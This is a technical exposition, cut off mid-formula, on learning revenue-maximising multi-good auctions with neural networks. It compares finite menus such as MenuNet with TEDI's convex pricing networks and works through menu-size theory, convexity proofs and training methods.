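| | 10 goods | 20 goods | 40 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bundles | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |
| Optimum (each good at 1) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
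| All goods as one bundle | 3.31 | 6.94 | 14.76 |
| MenuNet | 4.06 | 6.57 | 13.70 |
| TEDI-Discrete | 3.49 | 7.02 | out of memory |
| TEDI | 4.91 | 9.79 | 19.64 |

With ten goods, MenuNet earns 81% of the optimal revenue and TEDI earns 98%. With 20 or 40 goods, MenuNet earns less than selling a single well-priced bundle would, even though its menu could include that bundle.

Ma and colleagues gave MenuNet 64(m + 3) options, which is 832 for ten goods, so it could not contain the optimal menu. They suspect that the exponential number of bundles is the main reason for its low revenue. At ten goods, however, the limit on menu size can explain only a small part of the loss. Suppose the designer sells four goods separately at 1 each and packs the other six into three pairs, also at 1 each. A bidder buys a given pair with probability 3/4, so revenue is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 = 4.25. This menu contains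 2⁷ = 128 bundles and earns more than MenuNet did with 832 options. Selling eight goods separately and the last two as a pair earns 4.75 with 512 bundles, so training failed to find better menus that would have fit within the limit.

The same is true at 20 goods, where MenuNet had 1,472 options. Selling the goods in ten pairs, at a price of 1 per pair, gives a menu of 1,024 bundles and earns 7.5, compared with MenuNet's 6.57.

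The softened choice differed between the two methods. In these experiments, Ma and colleagues raised β to 4,096 for TEDI but only to 512 for MenuNet. They report that a higher β did not improve MenuNet's revenue, so this difference probably does not explain the gap.

### How long a list must be

A menu's size is the number of options it contains. For a single good, Myerson's result implies that one option is enough. For two goods, infinitely many may be necessary, as Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos proved in 2013. In such cases the optimal utility function is curved over some region of types, and neighbouring types there buy slightly different lotteries.

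Whether a finite menu comes close to the optimal revenue depends on the distribution of the bidder's values. In *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, Hart and Nisan (2013) proved that no fixed menu size guarantees any positive share of the optimal revenue for one bidder whose values for two or more goods may be correlated. For example, there is a distribution for which the best menu with a million options earns less than 1% of the optimum. The distribution depends on the menu size, so a longer menu might still do well for that same distribution.

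Menus without lotteries were already known to do arbitrarily badly with three or more goods, in a related model where the bidder wants only one good. With two goods, a menu without lotteries has at most three options besides "nothing". Hart and Nisan showed that three options cannot guarantee any positive share of the optimal revenue, even if the options can be lotteries, so the limit on the number of options is enough to cause the loss.

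If values are bounded, say between 0 and 1, the designer can at least limit the absolute loss in revenue. The designer rounds every probability in the optimal menu, however long, down to a multiple of a small step δ, and keeps only the cheapest of any options that become identical. This leaves at most (1/δ + 1)ᵐ options. Rounding lowers a type's value for an option by at most mδ, so no type can gain more than mδ by leaving its intended option. A small percentage cut in all prices then limits the revenue lost to switching, as in the repair of RegretNet for one bidder.

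With two uniform goods and a step of 0.0001, this argument guarantees revenue of about 0.528 with 100 million options. Three well-chosen options earn 0.549, so the guarantee is very loose for this distribution. It is compatible with Hart and Nisan's theorem because a loss of 0.02 is small when the optimal revenue is 0.549 but could be the entire revenue when the optimum is 0.02.

Rounding fails if values are unbounded, because even a tiny change in probability matters a lot to a bidder with a very high value. In *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan (2016) studied one bidder with independent values. They proved that for any number of goods m and any ε > 0, some finite menu size is enough to earn a share 1 − ε of the optimal revenue for all distributions, even if values are unbounded. This size is at most (m/ε) raised to a power proportional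 to m.

Their proof simplifies an optimal menu in four steps:

1. They ignore types that have very high values for two or more goods. Independence makes such types so rare that they contribute little revenue.
2. They replace each expensive option with options that sell only one good each. This costs little, because a type that pays a high price does so mainly for one good.
3. The expensive part of the menu now resembles a separate sale of each good, so Myerson's analysis applies, and two expensive options per good are enough.
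4. They round the remaining cheap options to a grid, with some care to prevent types with one very high value from switching to them.

The exponential size is partly unavoidable. Babaioff and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a menu needs exponentially many options in m to lose at most 1/m of the optimal revenue. They left open whether polynomially many options are enough when the allowed loss is a fixed share, such as 10%. Polynomially many are enough to come within any fixed share of the revenue from selling each good separately.

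This last theorem applies to the goods worth 0 or 1, because selling them separately is optimal. An exactly optimal menu must include all 2ᵐ bundles, but a much shorter one can come close. With a thousand of these goods, the bidder values about 500, and rarely fewer than 465. A menu that offers only the whole bundle, at a price of 465, therefore earns about 92% of the optimum. Approximating the optimum with a finite menu is hardest at intermediate numbers of goods, where there are too many bundles to list but the total value still varies too much for one price.

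Menu size is also a crude measure of complexity. Babaioff and colleagues note that its logarithm equals the amount of information a bidder must send to the designer. A bidder can choose among the 1,024 bundles of ten goods by answering ten yes-or-no questions. The mechanism is simple to describe and run, even though its menu is long.

Small menus are enough in practice when one bundle is nearly optimal, and Ma and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the performance of finite menus depends heavily on this condition. With one bidder and ten goods uniform on [0, 1], the single bundle earns 3.448 and MenuNet 3.447, while a mechanism conjectured to be optimal earns about 3.475. They think MenuNet probably learned only the single bundle, which earns less than 1% below that. With 20 uniform goods, MenuNet's revenue was slightly higher than TEDI's. Settling on one bundle loses far more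 revenue when each good is worth 0 or 1, because the single bundle then earns only 66% of the optimum for ten goods.

### Where training goes wrong

The softened choice makes revenue smooth, but it gives useful slopes only for options that some bidder might take. If option k has probability sₖ of being chosen, every term in the slope of revenue with respect to its price contains the factor sₖ. At β = 512, an option whose utility is 0.05 below that of the best option is chosen with probability less than one in a hundred billion. If this holds for every sampled type, training effectively stops adjusting the option, which stays on the menu without attracting any bidders.

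Designers therefore start with a soft choice and sharpen it gradually. Ma and colleagues began MenuNet's training at β = 16, where an option that is 0.05 worse than the best still has 45% of the best option's probability. After the first fifth of training, they raised β by 15% at regular intervals until it reached 512. With this schedule, weak options can improve early on, but any still unattractive when β becomes large remain so.

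As a result, the outcome depends on the random starting values. For two uniform goods, Ma and colleagues found that with some random seeds MenuNet learned only the option of buying both goods and missed both single-good options. They report revenue of 0.5475 for MenuNet, between 0.5443 for the best one-option menu and the optimal 0.5492. Shen and colleagues had come within 0.0004% of the optimum with MenuNet on the same distribution. They trained on the grid of types instead of random samples, which may account for some of the difference. Ma and colleagues report that TEDI learned similar prices whatever the seed, and they argue that learning one function is more stable than learning many separate points.

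A list also makes poor use of data. Every method in these experiments trained on 65,536 sampled types, which is at most one in sixteen of the 1,048,576 possible types when there are 20 goods worth 0 or 1. When a list is trained, each sampled bidder adjusts only the options it might plausibly choose, and most bundles are never the best choice for anyone in the sample. A pricing rule shares its parameters across all bundles, so a sale of one bundle also changes the prices of similar ones. TEDI reached 98% of the optimum with this sample size.

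When goods cost money to produce, training can also end with a mechanism that sells nothing. This happened in some runs of TEDI-Discrete and of GemNet, which learns a separate finite menu for each of several bidders. Ma and colleagues suggest that selling nothing, which earns zero profit, may be a saddle point, where the slope is zero in every direction although better mechanisms exist. They add that finite menus seem more easily disturbed during training and so more likely to get stuck there.

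The vanishing probabilities fit this account. An option priced below its production cost loses money each time a bidder takes it, so training raises its price. If all prices rise beyond what any sampled type would pay, every sale has a probability close to zero and the prices stop changing. For three settings with three bidders and ten goods, Ma and colleagues changed GemNet's random seed until it made a positive profit, which took two or three seeds. Their published GemNet figures for these settings leave out the failed runs, so they overstate what a designer could expect from a single attempt.

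TEDI-Discrete is the paper's most direct test of how much revenue a finite list loses. For each bidder, a network produces 32(m + 3) outcomes, or 416 for ten goods. TEDI's pricing network then prices each outcome, and training uses the ordinary softened choice over the list. For ten goods worth 0 or 1, revenue falls from 4.91 with TEDI to 3.49 with TEDI-Discrete. For three bidders and ten goods with uniform values, profit falls from 1.73 to 1.42 when only the first copy of each good costs money. If each copy costs 0.5 instead, TEDI earns 2.20 and TEDI-Discrete earns nothing.

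TEDI-Discrete keeps TEDI's pricing network, so the way it represents prices cannot be the cause of these losses. They could come from the list or from the new training method, because the experiment introduces both at once. For the goods worth 0 or 1, the length of the list is again not what limits revenue, since a menu that sells six of them separately and the other four as two pairs contains only 256 bundles and earns 4.5. The loss is much smaller where one bundle is nearly optimal. For one bidder and ten uniform goods, TEDI-Discrete earned 3.43 and TEDI earned 3.46.

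## Convex prices that guarantee truthfulness

TEDI, the method of Ma and colleagues, replaces the list of options with a price function. For each bidder, a neural network takes an outcome and the other bidders' reports and returns a price, so every point of the outcome space is on offer. By the menu principle, the mechanism is truthful if each bidder receives the outcome it prefers most at these prices. Ma and colleagues allow only prices that are convex in the bidder's own outcome, meaning that the straight line between any two points on the graph of the price never runs below the graph. They prove that this restriction does not rule out any truthful mechanism.

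### The equivalence theorem

With the other bidders' reports fixed, price(x) is what a bidder pays for outcome x. By the theorem, any set of pricing rules, one per bidder, gives a truthful and individually rational mechanism if each rule is convex in x and charges at most zero for x = 0, the outcome of receiving nothing. Conversely, every truthful and individually rational mechanism has a set of such rules that produces the same outcomes and payments at every type profile.

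Constructing a mechanism from prices is easy and does not require convexity. The menu principle gives truthfulness, and because receiving nothing costs at most zero, a bidder's best outcome never gives it negative utility.

For the converse, take a truthful and individually rational mechanism in which type t gets outcome x(t), pays p(t) and has utility u(t) = t · x(t) − p(t). How cheaply could the designer offer some other outcome x? If x cost less than t · x − u(t), type t would abandon its intended outcome and take x. The price must therefore be at least t · x − u(t) for every type t, and the lowest price that meets all these conditions is

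price(x) = sup over t of [t · x − u(t)],

where "sup" means the maximum, or the value approached if no type attains it. This rule does everything the theorem requires:

- It is convex. For a fixed type, t · x − u(t) is a linear function of x, and the upper edge of a collection of linear functions is always convex.
- It charges at most zero for nothing. At x = 0 the formula gives minus the lowest utility of any type, and individual rationality keeps that utility at zero or above.
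- It charges the old payments. Putting t itself into the formula shows that price(x(t)) is at least p(t). For any other type t′, truthfulness means u(t′) ≥ t′ · x(t) − p(t), so t′ · x(t) − u(t′) is at most p(t). The price is exactly p(t).
- It leads to the old choices. For any x, price(x) ≥ t · x − u(t), so type t gets at most u(t) from x, and it already gets u(t) from x(t).

With several bidders, the designer repeats the construction for each bidder and each combination of the others' reports. Ma and colleagues also allow for an extra value c(x) that does not depend on the type. The price minus c(x) must then be convex, and the proof is otherwise the same.

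The formula gives the lowest possible prices, but the designer can charge more for outcomes that no type takes. For one bidder and ten goods with uniform values, TEDI learned to charge about 1.2 for a single good, while the mechanism conjectured to be optimal charges 0.91. No type values a good at more than 1, so TEDI's price in effect removes the option of buying just one. This loses little revenue because hardly any type wants only one of the ten goods.

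### Rochet's characterisation

The construction turns a utility function over types into a price function over outcomes. Applying the same operation to the price recovers the utility: u(t) is the maximum over x of t · x − price(x). Utility is therefore convex in the type for the same reason that price is convex in the outcome. This is Rochet's 1987 theorem. RochetNet represents the convex utility function, while TEDI represents the convex price function.

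Rochet's original theorem is more general and applies to any preferences in which money enters utility linearly, as Rochet (2024) recalls in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*. Payments that make an allocation truthful exist exactly when the allocation passes a test on every closed cycle of types. For each type in the cycle, the test measures how much more that type values the previous type's outcome than the previous type does, and the sum of these differences must not be positive. When values are linear in the type, as they are here, an allocation passes the test exactly when it gives the slopes of a convex utility function. Rochet credits the mathematics of this linear case to Tyrrell Rockafellar.

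For a single good the test reduces to a simple rule, that higher types get at least as much. With several goods this is not enough, as Rochet already noted in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). Suppose a designer wants to give type (0, 0) good 2, type (0, 1) both goods, and type (1, 0) nothing. Payments exist that stop any two of these types from envying each other, but none work for all three:

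- Type (0, 1) values good 2 at 1 more than type (0, 0) does, so its utility must be at least 1 higher.
- Type (1, 0) values the pair at 1, just as type (0, 1) does, so its utility must be at least as high as that of type (0, 1).
- Type (0, 0) could take "nothing" on the same terms as type (1, 0), so its utility must be at least as high as that of type (1, 0).

Together, the constraints around the cycle would require type (0, 0)'s utility to be at least 1 higher than itself, which is impossible. A network that outputs allocations directly would have to avoid every such cycle, of any length. A designer who sets prices avoids them automatically, because choices made at fixed prices cannot form such a cycle.

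### One good, where convexity costs nothing

Suppose the designer has one good and one bidder with a value t uniform on [0, 1], and charges √x/2 for receiving the good with probability x. This price is not convex, because a half chance costs 0.354, more than half the 0.5 charged for certainty. The bidder's utility is tx − √x/2, which is highest at x = 0 or x = 1. The bidder therefore buys the good outright if t is above 1/2 and buys nothing otherwise, so the designer earns 1/4 on average.

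Now apply the formula. Utility is max(0, t − 1/2), and tx minus this is highest at t = 1/2, so

price(x) = x/2.

This straight line is the convex envelope of √x/2, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. It amounts to a posted price of 1/2 and also earns 1/4. The change affects only type 1/2, which is now indifferent among all lotteries and has probability zero.

Bidders have no reason to buy a lottery priced above the convex envelope. If a chance x of getting the good costs √x/2, a half chance costs about 0.35. A bidder could get the same chance for 0.25 on average by tossing a coin between buying nothing and buying the good for 0.5. At least one of those two options is as good for the bidder as the toss, so it is better than buying the half chance.

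A strictly convex price sells lotteries. If the designer charges x²/2 for receiving the good with probability x, type t maximises tx − x²/2 by choosing x = t and pays t²/2, which averages 1/6. The slope of a price function is the price per unit of the next small increment of probability. Under a convex price each increment costs at least as much as the last, so a bidder buys increments until the slope reaches its value. The designer in effect sells each increment at its own posted price. An increment with slope r between 0 and 1 earns r(1 − r) per unit of probability on average, and for x²/2 the average of x(1 − x) over all increments is again 1/6. A posted price of 1/2 earns 1/4, the maximum of r(1 − r), so no convex price beats it, and by the equivalence theorem no truthful mechanism does either. Rochet attributes the general result, that a posted price is always optimal for one good and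 one bidder, to a 1983 paper by Riley and Zeckhauser.

The price √x/2 is just as truthful as x/2 if the mechanism always finds the bidder's best outcome, but a computer has to search for that outcome, and convexity makes the search reliable. Suppose the search starts at x = 0.1 and moves in whichever direction raises the bidder's utility, calculated from its reported value. The slope of √x/2 there is 0.79, so if a bidder with value 0.7 reports truthfully, the search ends at x = 0 and the bidder gets nothing, although buying the good for 0.5 would give it utility 0.2. If it reports 0.8 instead, the search ends at x = 1 and the bidder gets the good, so the mechanism as run is not truthful. With a convex price, every local maximum of the bidder's utility is also a global maximum, so a careful search from any starting point finds the best outcome.

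### Building a network that is convex in some of its inputs

The simplest flexible convex function is the maximum of several linear functions, which mathematicians call max-affine. For two goods with uniform values, a maximum of two linear functions is enough:

price(x) = max(0.667x₁ + 0.195x₂, 0.195x₁ + 0.667x₂).

It charges 2/3 for either good alone and 0.862 for the pair, and no type strictly prefers a lottery, so this is the optimal mechanism. The sup formula also produces max-affine prices when it runs over a finite list of types. Each linear piece then has a type as its coefficients and minus that type's utility as its constant term. In this example, the types (0.667, 0.195) and (0.195, 0.667) both have zero utility.

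Input-convex networks, which Brandon Amos, Lei Xu and Zico Kolter introduced in 2017, build convex functions in layers. In the form that Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, analyse, each layer computes

z_new = max(0, Wz + Ux + b)

from the previous layer's output z and the original input x, and every entry of W must be zero or positive. The proof that the result is convex goes layer by layer. If every component of z is convex in x, then a sum of these components with nonnegative weights is convex. Adding the linear term Ux + b does not change that, whatever the signs in U. Taking the larger of a convex function and zero gives another convex function. A negative entry in W would break the argument, because it would turn a function that bends upwards into one that bends downwards.

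A bidder's price also depends on the other bidders' reports, y. The network should be convex in x but unrestricted in y, because requiring convexity in y could rule out the best price. In a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, the price of x is max(y, 1/2) · x, which is also convex in y. But if bidders' values are correlated, a rival's report gives information about what the bidder would pay, and the best price could rise and then fall as y increases.

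Ma and colleagues designed the Partial GroupMax Network for this purpose. Their starting point was a fully convex network that Xavier Warin proposed in *The GroupMax neural network approximation of convex functions* (2022). For three bidders and ten goods, it computes a price as follows:

1. An ordinary network reads the other bidders' reports y and outputs weights and constants for 832 linear functions of x. They can have either sign.
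2. The network evaluates these functions at x and sorts the results into 26 groups of 32. It keeps only the largest number in each group, so it now has 26 convex functions of x.
3. Another ordinary network reads y and outputs weights for combining the 26 numbers into 832 new ones. These weights must be positive, so the network passes them through the function log(1 + eᶻ), which is always above zero. It also adds a linear function of x, with weights of either sign.
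4. The network takes group maxima again, and a last set of positive weights, plus another linear function of x, reduces the 26 results to one number, f(x, y).
5. The price is f(x, y) − f(0, y), so receiving nothing always costs zero.

For any given y, the weights are fixed, so the layer-by-layer argument shows that the price is convex in x. The report y affects the price only through the networks that produce the weights, so the price can depend on y in any continuous way. All bidders share one set of parameters. With a single bidder there is no y, and training adjusts the weights directly.

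Ma and colleagues take two steps to keep the network trainable. They replace the exact maximum, which passes the training signal to only one number in each group, with a slightly smoothed one that is still convex and exceeds the true maximum by less than 0.001. They also start the positive weights at a smaller scale than usual, because the terms each layer adds up would otherwise accumulate instead of largely cancelling, as positive and negative terms do in an ordinary network.

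A price rule can be far shorter when written with groups than as a single maximum. Suppose a designer sells 40 goods in 20 pairs, at a price of 1 per pair. The price of x is the sum, over the pairs, of the larger of the two probabilities, which takes 20 groups of two. Written as one maximum, the same function needs a separate linear piece for every way of picking one good from each pair, which is 2²⁰, or about a million. A finite menu would also need about a million options.

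### What a large enough network can express

Ma and colleagues prove that Partial GroupMax Networks are universal approximators of functions that are continuous in x and y and convex in x. If x ranges over a closed, bounded and convex set and y over a closed and bounded one, then for any ε > 0 some network stays within ε of the function everywhere. The proof relies on *Parameterized Convex Universal Approximators for Decision-Making Problems* (Kim and Kim, 2022), which proves the same result for parameterised max-affine (PMA) functions. These are maxima of linear functions of x whose coefficients depend continuously on y. A Partial GroupMax Network with one hidden layer and a single group is exactly such a function, so the result applies to it too.

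This guarantees that a good network exists but does not limit its size. For smooth convex functions of d variables, Park and Kim prove that the worst-case error of the best single maximum of K linear pieces shrinks only in proportion to K^(−1/d). Halving this error therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many pieces, or 1,024 times as many for ten goods. Their error measure includes slope as well as value, which is right for prices because a bidder's choice depends on the slope.

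The proof that no max-affine function can do better uses a quadratic price, (x₁² + … + x_d²)/2, under which type t buys x = t. The gradient of this price at x is x itself, so the gradients fill a d-dimensional region. A maximum of K linear pieces has at most K different gradients, and K points cover such a region thinly when d is large. But the quadratic is a sum of d one-good prices. A network with one group per good and k linear functions in each group could approximate it with only dk functions, because the sum of the group maxima has kᵈ pieces. A layered network can therefore be small when the best price has a simple structure, but that structure is not guaranteed.

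The full-expressiveness theorem applies universal approximation to what the designer earns. Ma and colleagues prove that TEDI networks, if they can be as large as necessary, come arbitrarily close to the highest expected utility that the designer could get from any truthful and individually rational mechanism. The theorem has several conditions:

- Each bidder can receive any outcome, whatever the others receive, so the designer must be able to supply as many copies as bidders choose.
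- The designer's utility is continuous and never falls when a bidder pays more. The network always charges exactly zero for nothing, and this condition ensures that the designer loses nothing by it.
- The types have a probability density, so no single type profile has positive probability.

The last condition excludes goods worth exactly 0 or 1, the example that motivates TEDI. A direct argument covers that example, because a network can represent the price x₁ + … + xₘ exactly.

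The proof also assumes that the best prices vary continuously with the other bidders' reports, which truthfulness does not require. Suppose a bidder's value is uniform on [0, 1/2] when its rival reports less than 1/2, and uniform on [1/2, 1] otherwise. The best price for one good then jumps from 1/4 to 1/2 as the rival's report passes 1/2. A continuous rule can approximate this jump with a steep rise over a narrow band of reports, so its price would be wrong for few type profiles. It therefore looks possible to extend the proof to discontinuous prices, but the published version does not do so.

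### Close prices and distant choices

Prices close to the best ones do not necessarily earn close to the best revenue. If a bidder values a good at 0.5, revenue is 0.5 at a price of 0.5 and zero at a price of 0.501. Hart and Nisan open *The Root of Revenue Continuity* with a similar example that varies the buyer's value instead of the price. A seller who charges $1 earns $1 from a buyer whose value is $1.01 and nothing from one whose value is $0.99.

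The density condition makes such cases rare. If two price functions never differ by more than δ, a bidder's utilities under them differ by at most δ. The outcome is the slope of utility with respect to type, so if the two outcomes were far apart over a wide range of types, the utilities would differ by more than δ. For one good with values and outcomes on [0, 1], Ma and colleagues prove that the average change in a bidder's outcome, over uniformly distributed types, is at most √(2δ). With m goods, the sum of these average changes is at most m√(2δ).

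The square root makes this bound much weaker than the bound on prices. For example, ten straight pieces that agree with the price x²/2 at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 differ from it by at most 0.00125. But if they replace that price, a bidder who used to buy x = t now buys the nearest multiple of 0.1. This changes its outcome by 0.025 on average, 20 times the largest difference in price. To make the choices ten times as accurate, the prices have to be a hundred times as accurate.

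For revenue, a uniform discount removes the need for a density, much as it repaired RegretNet for one bidder. Let f be the best price function and g a network's approximation that is within δ of it everywhere. A type that would buy x at the prices f can gain at most 2δ by choosing something else at the prices g, so 2δ takes the place of regret in the earlier bound. If the designer cuts every price in g by a fraction η, a type that switches from x to x′ must have

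g(x′) ≥ g(x) − 2δ/η.

Each type therefore buys something almost as expensive as before. For two uniform goods with optimal revenue of 0.549, a price error of 0.0001 and a discount of 2% guarantee revenue of about 0.528. The bound applies to each type separately, so it also holds when goods are worth either 0 or 1. The discounted prices are still convex, so TEDI can express them. The argument does not extend directly to profit, because the new choice x′ might cost more to produce.

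Hart and Nisan also use the discount when the prices are right but the distribution of types is slightly wrong. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values must shift to turn one distribution into the other. If a mechanism earns at most M from one distribution, then cutting its prices by a fraction ε/(2M) ensures that it earns at most ε less from any distribution within a distance of ε²/(4M). With M = 0.549 and ε = 0.01, the discount is 0.9% and the distance is about 0.00005. This matters for any method trained on samples, since a finite sample never matches the true distribution exactly. The result is for one bidder.

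### Replacing the network

To test how much the network's design matters, Ma and colleagues kept TEDI's training method and replaced its network with three others. The first is the partially convex version of Amos, Xu and Kolter's network (PICNN), the second is the PMA network, which takes a single maximum of 16(m + 3) linear functions, and the third is a plain network with no convexity constraint. The table compares the designer's average profit with the profit from selling each good separately and optimally.

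| Setting | TEDI | PICNN | PMA | Plain network | Separate sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 uniform goods | 0.548 | 0.544 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 bidder, 10 uniform goods | 3.46 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 1 bidder, 10 goods worth 0 or 1 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.96 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 bidder, 20 goods worth 0 or 1 | 9.79 | 9.53 | 9.58 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 3 bidders, 10 uniform goods, first copy costs 1 | 1.73 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.30 |
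| 3 bidders, 10 uniform goods, each copy costs 0.5 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 1.84 | 0 | 1.88 |

The plain network earned nothing in any of these settings. Its prices would be truthful if bidders always received their best outcome, so the failure comes from the search for that outcome. Ma and colleagues point out that their training method samples bidders' choices with a procedure that converges quickly only when prices are convex.

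PMA did slightly better than TEDI on ten goods worth 0 or 1, where the optimal price is a single linear function. On uniform goods with one bidder, it earned slightly less than selling each good separately. Ma and colleagues suspect that it learned only a linear price there, which amounts to selling separately. PMA's limit on the number of linear functions cannot be the cause. For two uniform goods it had 80, and the optimal price needs two. For ten uniform goods it had 208, and ten are enough to sell the whole bundle at a price P, by charging P times the largest of the ten probabilities. That would have earned 3.45 instead of 2.49. PMA is also a universal approximator, by the same theorem that TEDI's proof uses. The difference between the two must therefore come mainly from how well they train.

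Nobody has proved that PICNN is a universal approximator, or found a function that it cannot approximate. Ma and colleagues conclude from its lower profit that it is "highly unlikely" to be one, but the results with one bidder do not support this inference. With one bidder there are no other reports to use as input, so a PICNN is an ordinary input-convex network. Park and Kim show that such networks can represent every max-affine function exactly, so they can approximate any continuous convex price. When goods are worth 0 or 1, the optimal price is linear, which even a small input-convex network can represent, yet PICNN still earned less than TEDI. The gap is much wider with three bidders when the first copy of each good costs 1. This may be because PICNN handles the other bidders' reports poorly, but it may also be because of training.

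### Does the number of goods matter?

The claim that TEDI is "dimension-insensitive" has weaker support than the claims that it is "truthful" and "expressive". Its formal support is one construction, in which Ma and colleagues represent the optimal price for goods worth 0 or 1 with a network that has no hidden layer, which works because that price is linear. For other distributions, there is no proof that the best prices have a short description or that training would find it. In the published paper, they present insensitivity to dimension as a belief, based on the general ability of neural networks to discover simple structure.

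The experiments support the claim over the range they cover. On goods worth 0 or 1, TEDI's share of the optimal revenue stayed at 98% from 10 goods to 40. The published sizes imply that its network has about 3,500 parameters for ten such goods, while MenuNet's list used about 9,200. The network sums the maxima of 26 groups of 12 functions, so its price function can have far more linear pieces than the 312 functions it is built from.

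Ma and colleagues also propose a test for settings where the optimum is unknown. When the goods are alike and values and costs add up across them, a designer can split 20 goods into two sets of ten and run the best ten-good mechanism on each, so the best profit must at least double from ten goods to 20. For three bidders with uniform values and copies that cost 0.5 each, TEDI's profit rose from 2.20 to 4.66, while the profit of GemNet, which uses finite menus, rose from 1.28 to 1.85. GemNet's profit less than doubled, so it captured a smaller share of the optimum as goods were added. TEDI's result is consistent with insensitivity, but a method that missed the same share of the optimum at every size would also pass.

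With 20 uniform goods and one bidder, TEDI earned 7.52, no more than selling the whole bundle at its best price, while the mechanism conjectured to be optimal earns about 7.56. The largest experiments had 40 goods for one bidder and 30 for three. With several bidders, the computation needed to evaluate the network grows roughly with the cube of the number of goods, because the networks that generate the weights grow too. Ma and colleagues list finding an architecture that needs less computation as an open problem.

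## Training and running a mechanism with infinitely many outcomes

Every setting of TEDI's network gives convex prices, and so a truthful mechanism. Training only has to find the setting with the highest expected utility for the designer. It computes how that utility changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to raise it. But the designer's utility depends on the bidder's best choice, which jumps as prices change. As with finite menus, slopes calculated from exact choices therefore miss the sales that a higher price would lose.

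RochetNet and MenuNet solve this with a softened choice, whose probabilities they compute by summing one exponential for each option on the list. A pricing rule has no list to sum over, and a grid with ten points per good would need ten billion points for ten goods, which brings back the problem that the pricing rule was meant to remove. TEDI therefore keeps the softened choice but samples from it without computing the probabilities.

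### Softened choice without a list

Ma and colleagues begin by drawing 65,536 type profiles from the distribution, and they replace the designer's expected utility with its average over these profiles. For each profile, every bidder then picks a random outcome with density

q(x) = e^(βu(x)) / Z, where u(x) = t · x − price(x)

and Z is the integral of e^(βu(x)) over the whole outcome space, so that the density integrates to 1. Bidders pick independently of each other. As β grows, the density concentrates on the best outcome.

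If prices are convex, a softened bidder's average utility is at most m/β below the best available, where m is the number of goods. To prove this, let D(x) be the shortfall of outcome x, and stretch the outcome space around the best outcome by a factor β. Because utility is concave, the integral of e^(−βD) over the stretched space never falls as β rises. This integral equals βᵐ∫e^(−βD(x))dx, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to β is m/β minus the average of D. That derivative can't be negative, so the average of D is at most m/β. For ten goods and β = 512, the limit is about 0.02.

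### The covariance identity

A change in the network's parameters affects the designer in two ways, by changing what bidders pay for a given outcome and by changing which outcomes they pick. Write u₀(x) for the designer's utility and ∇ for the slope with respect to the parameters. By the product rule,

∇E[u₀] = ∫ ∇u₀(x) q(x) dx + ∫ u₀(x) ∇q(x) dx.

The first integral is the average slope with choices held fixed. For the second, take the logarithm of the density, log q(x) = βu(x) − log Z. The slope of log Z is

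(1/Z) ∫ β∇u(x) e^(βu(x)) dx = E[β∇u],

so ∇q(x) = q(x)(β∇u(x) − E[β∇u]). The second integral is therefore the average of u₀ times the deviation of β∇u from its own average, which is a covariance:

∇E[u₀] = E[∇u₀] + Cov(u₀, β∇u).

Ma and colleagues call this the covariance trick. Raising a parameter shifts bidders towards outcomes whose utility rises more than average, and the covariance measures whether the designer does better on those outcomes. With several bidders, the densities multiply and their logarithms add, so β∇u becomes a sum over bidders. The integral Z has dropped out, and both remaining terms are averages that can be estimated from samples.

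### One good by hand

Suppose the designer sells one good and charges r·x for receiving it with probability x. Take a bidder with value 0.6 and set r = 0.5 and β = 20. Its utility is 0.1x, so the density of x is proportional to e^(2x) on [0, 1]. The mean of x is 1/(1 − e⁻²) − 1/2 ≈ 0.657, and its variance is 1/4 − e⁻²/(1 − e⁻²)² ≈ 0.069. Revenue is rx, with slope x in r, and the bidder's utility (0.6 − r)x has slope −x. The identity gives

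E[x] − βr·Var(x) = 0.657 − 20 × 0.5 × 0.069 ≈ −0.03.

With an exact choice, the bidder takes x = 1 and the slope is 1. The softened bidder receives the good only about two thirds of the time, so a price increase brings in less. The bidder also responds to the increase by moving towards smaller x, which reduces the slope by 0.69.

For this bidder alone, the exact slope is right and the softened one is badly wrong, but the reverse is true on average over types. If values are uniform on [0, 1], expected revenue is flat at r = 0.5, yet the exact slope averages 0.5 because it omits the lost sales, which all occur at the single type whose value equals the price. Softening spreads this loss over the types near the price. Summed over uniform types, the covariance term equals −r times the increase in E[x] from the lowest type to the highest. That increase approaches 1 as β grows, so the average slope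 approaches the correct value, (1 − r) − r.

| β | Slope, value 0.6 | Slope, value 0.5 | Average slope, uniform values | Price where the average slope is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.03 | −0.33 | 0.100 | 0.564 |
| 100 | 0.40 | −3.7 | 0.020 | 0.510 |
| 512 | 0.88 | −20.8 | 0.004 | 0.502 |
| 4,096 | 0.99 | −170 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |

Training with β as low as 20 does little harm, since the designer would charge 0.564 and earn 0.246 from exact bidders instead of 0.25. A large β removes this bias but makes the estimate noisier, because fewer types provide information about lost sales. At β = 4,096, about 80% of the covariance term comes from types within 0.0025 of the price, and a batch of 4,096 uniform draws contains only about 20 such types.

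TEDI's training therefore starts with a low β and raises it to its maximum over 5,000 updates. The maximum is 512 in most of Ma and colleagues' experiments and 4,096 in those with goods worth 0 or 1.

Those goods need the higher value of β because the softened designer has to price below the bidder's value. If a good is worth 1 to the bidder and its price is r, the softened bidder takes it with average probability of about 1 − 1/(β(1 − r)), so pricing very close to 1 loses sales. The best softened price is 1 − 1/√β, which is 0.956 at β = 512 and 0.984 at β = 4,096. Exact bidders facing a price of 0.984 per good would pay 98.4% of the optimal revenue, and TEDI earned about 98%. If training ended near the best softened prices, finite β explains at least three quarters of TEDI's shortfall. It would also explain why the shortfall stayed the same from ten goods to 40, since each good loses the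 same share of revenue.

### Two samples and a loss function

Training estimates the covariance by keeping two independent outcomes, y and z, for every bidder in every profile. Half the average product of two differences between independent draws is a covariance, so the expression

½[∇u₀(y) + ∇u₀(z) + (u₀(y) − u₀(z)) · (β∇u(y) − β∇u(z))]

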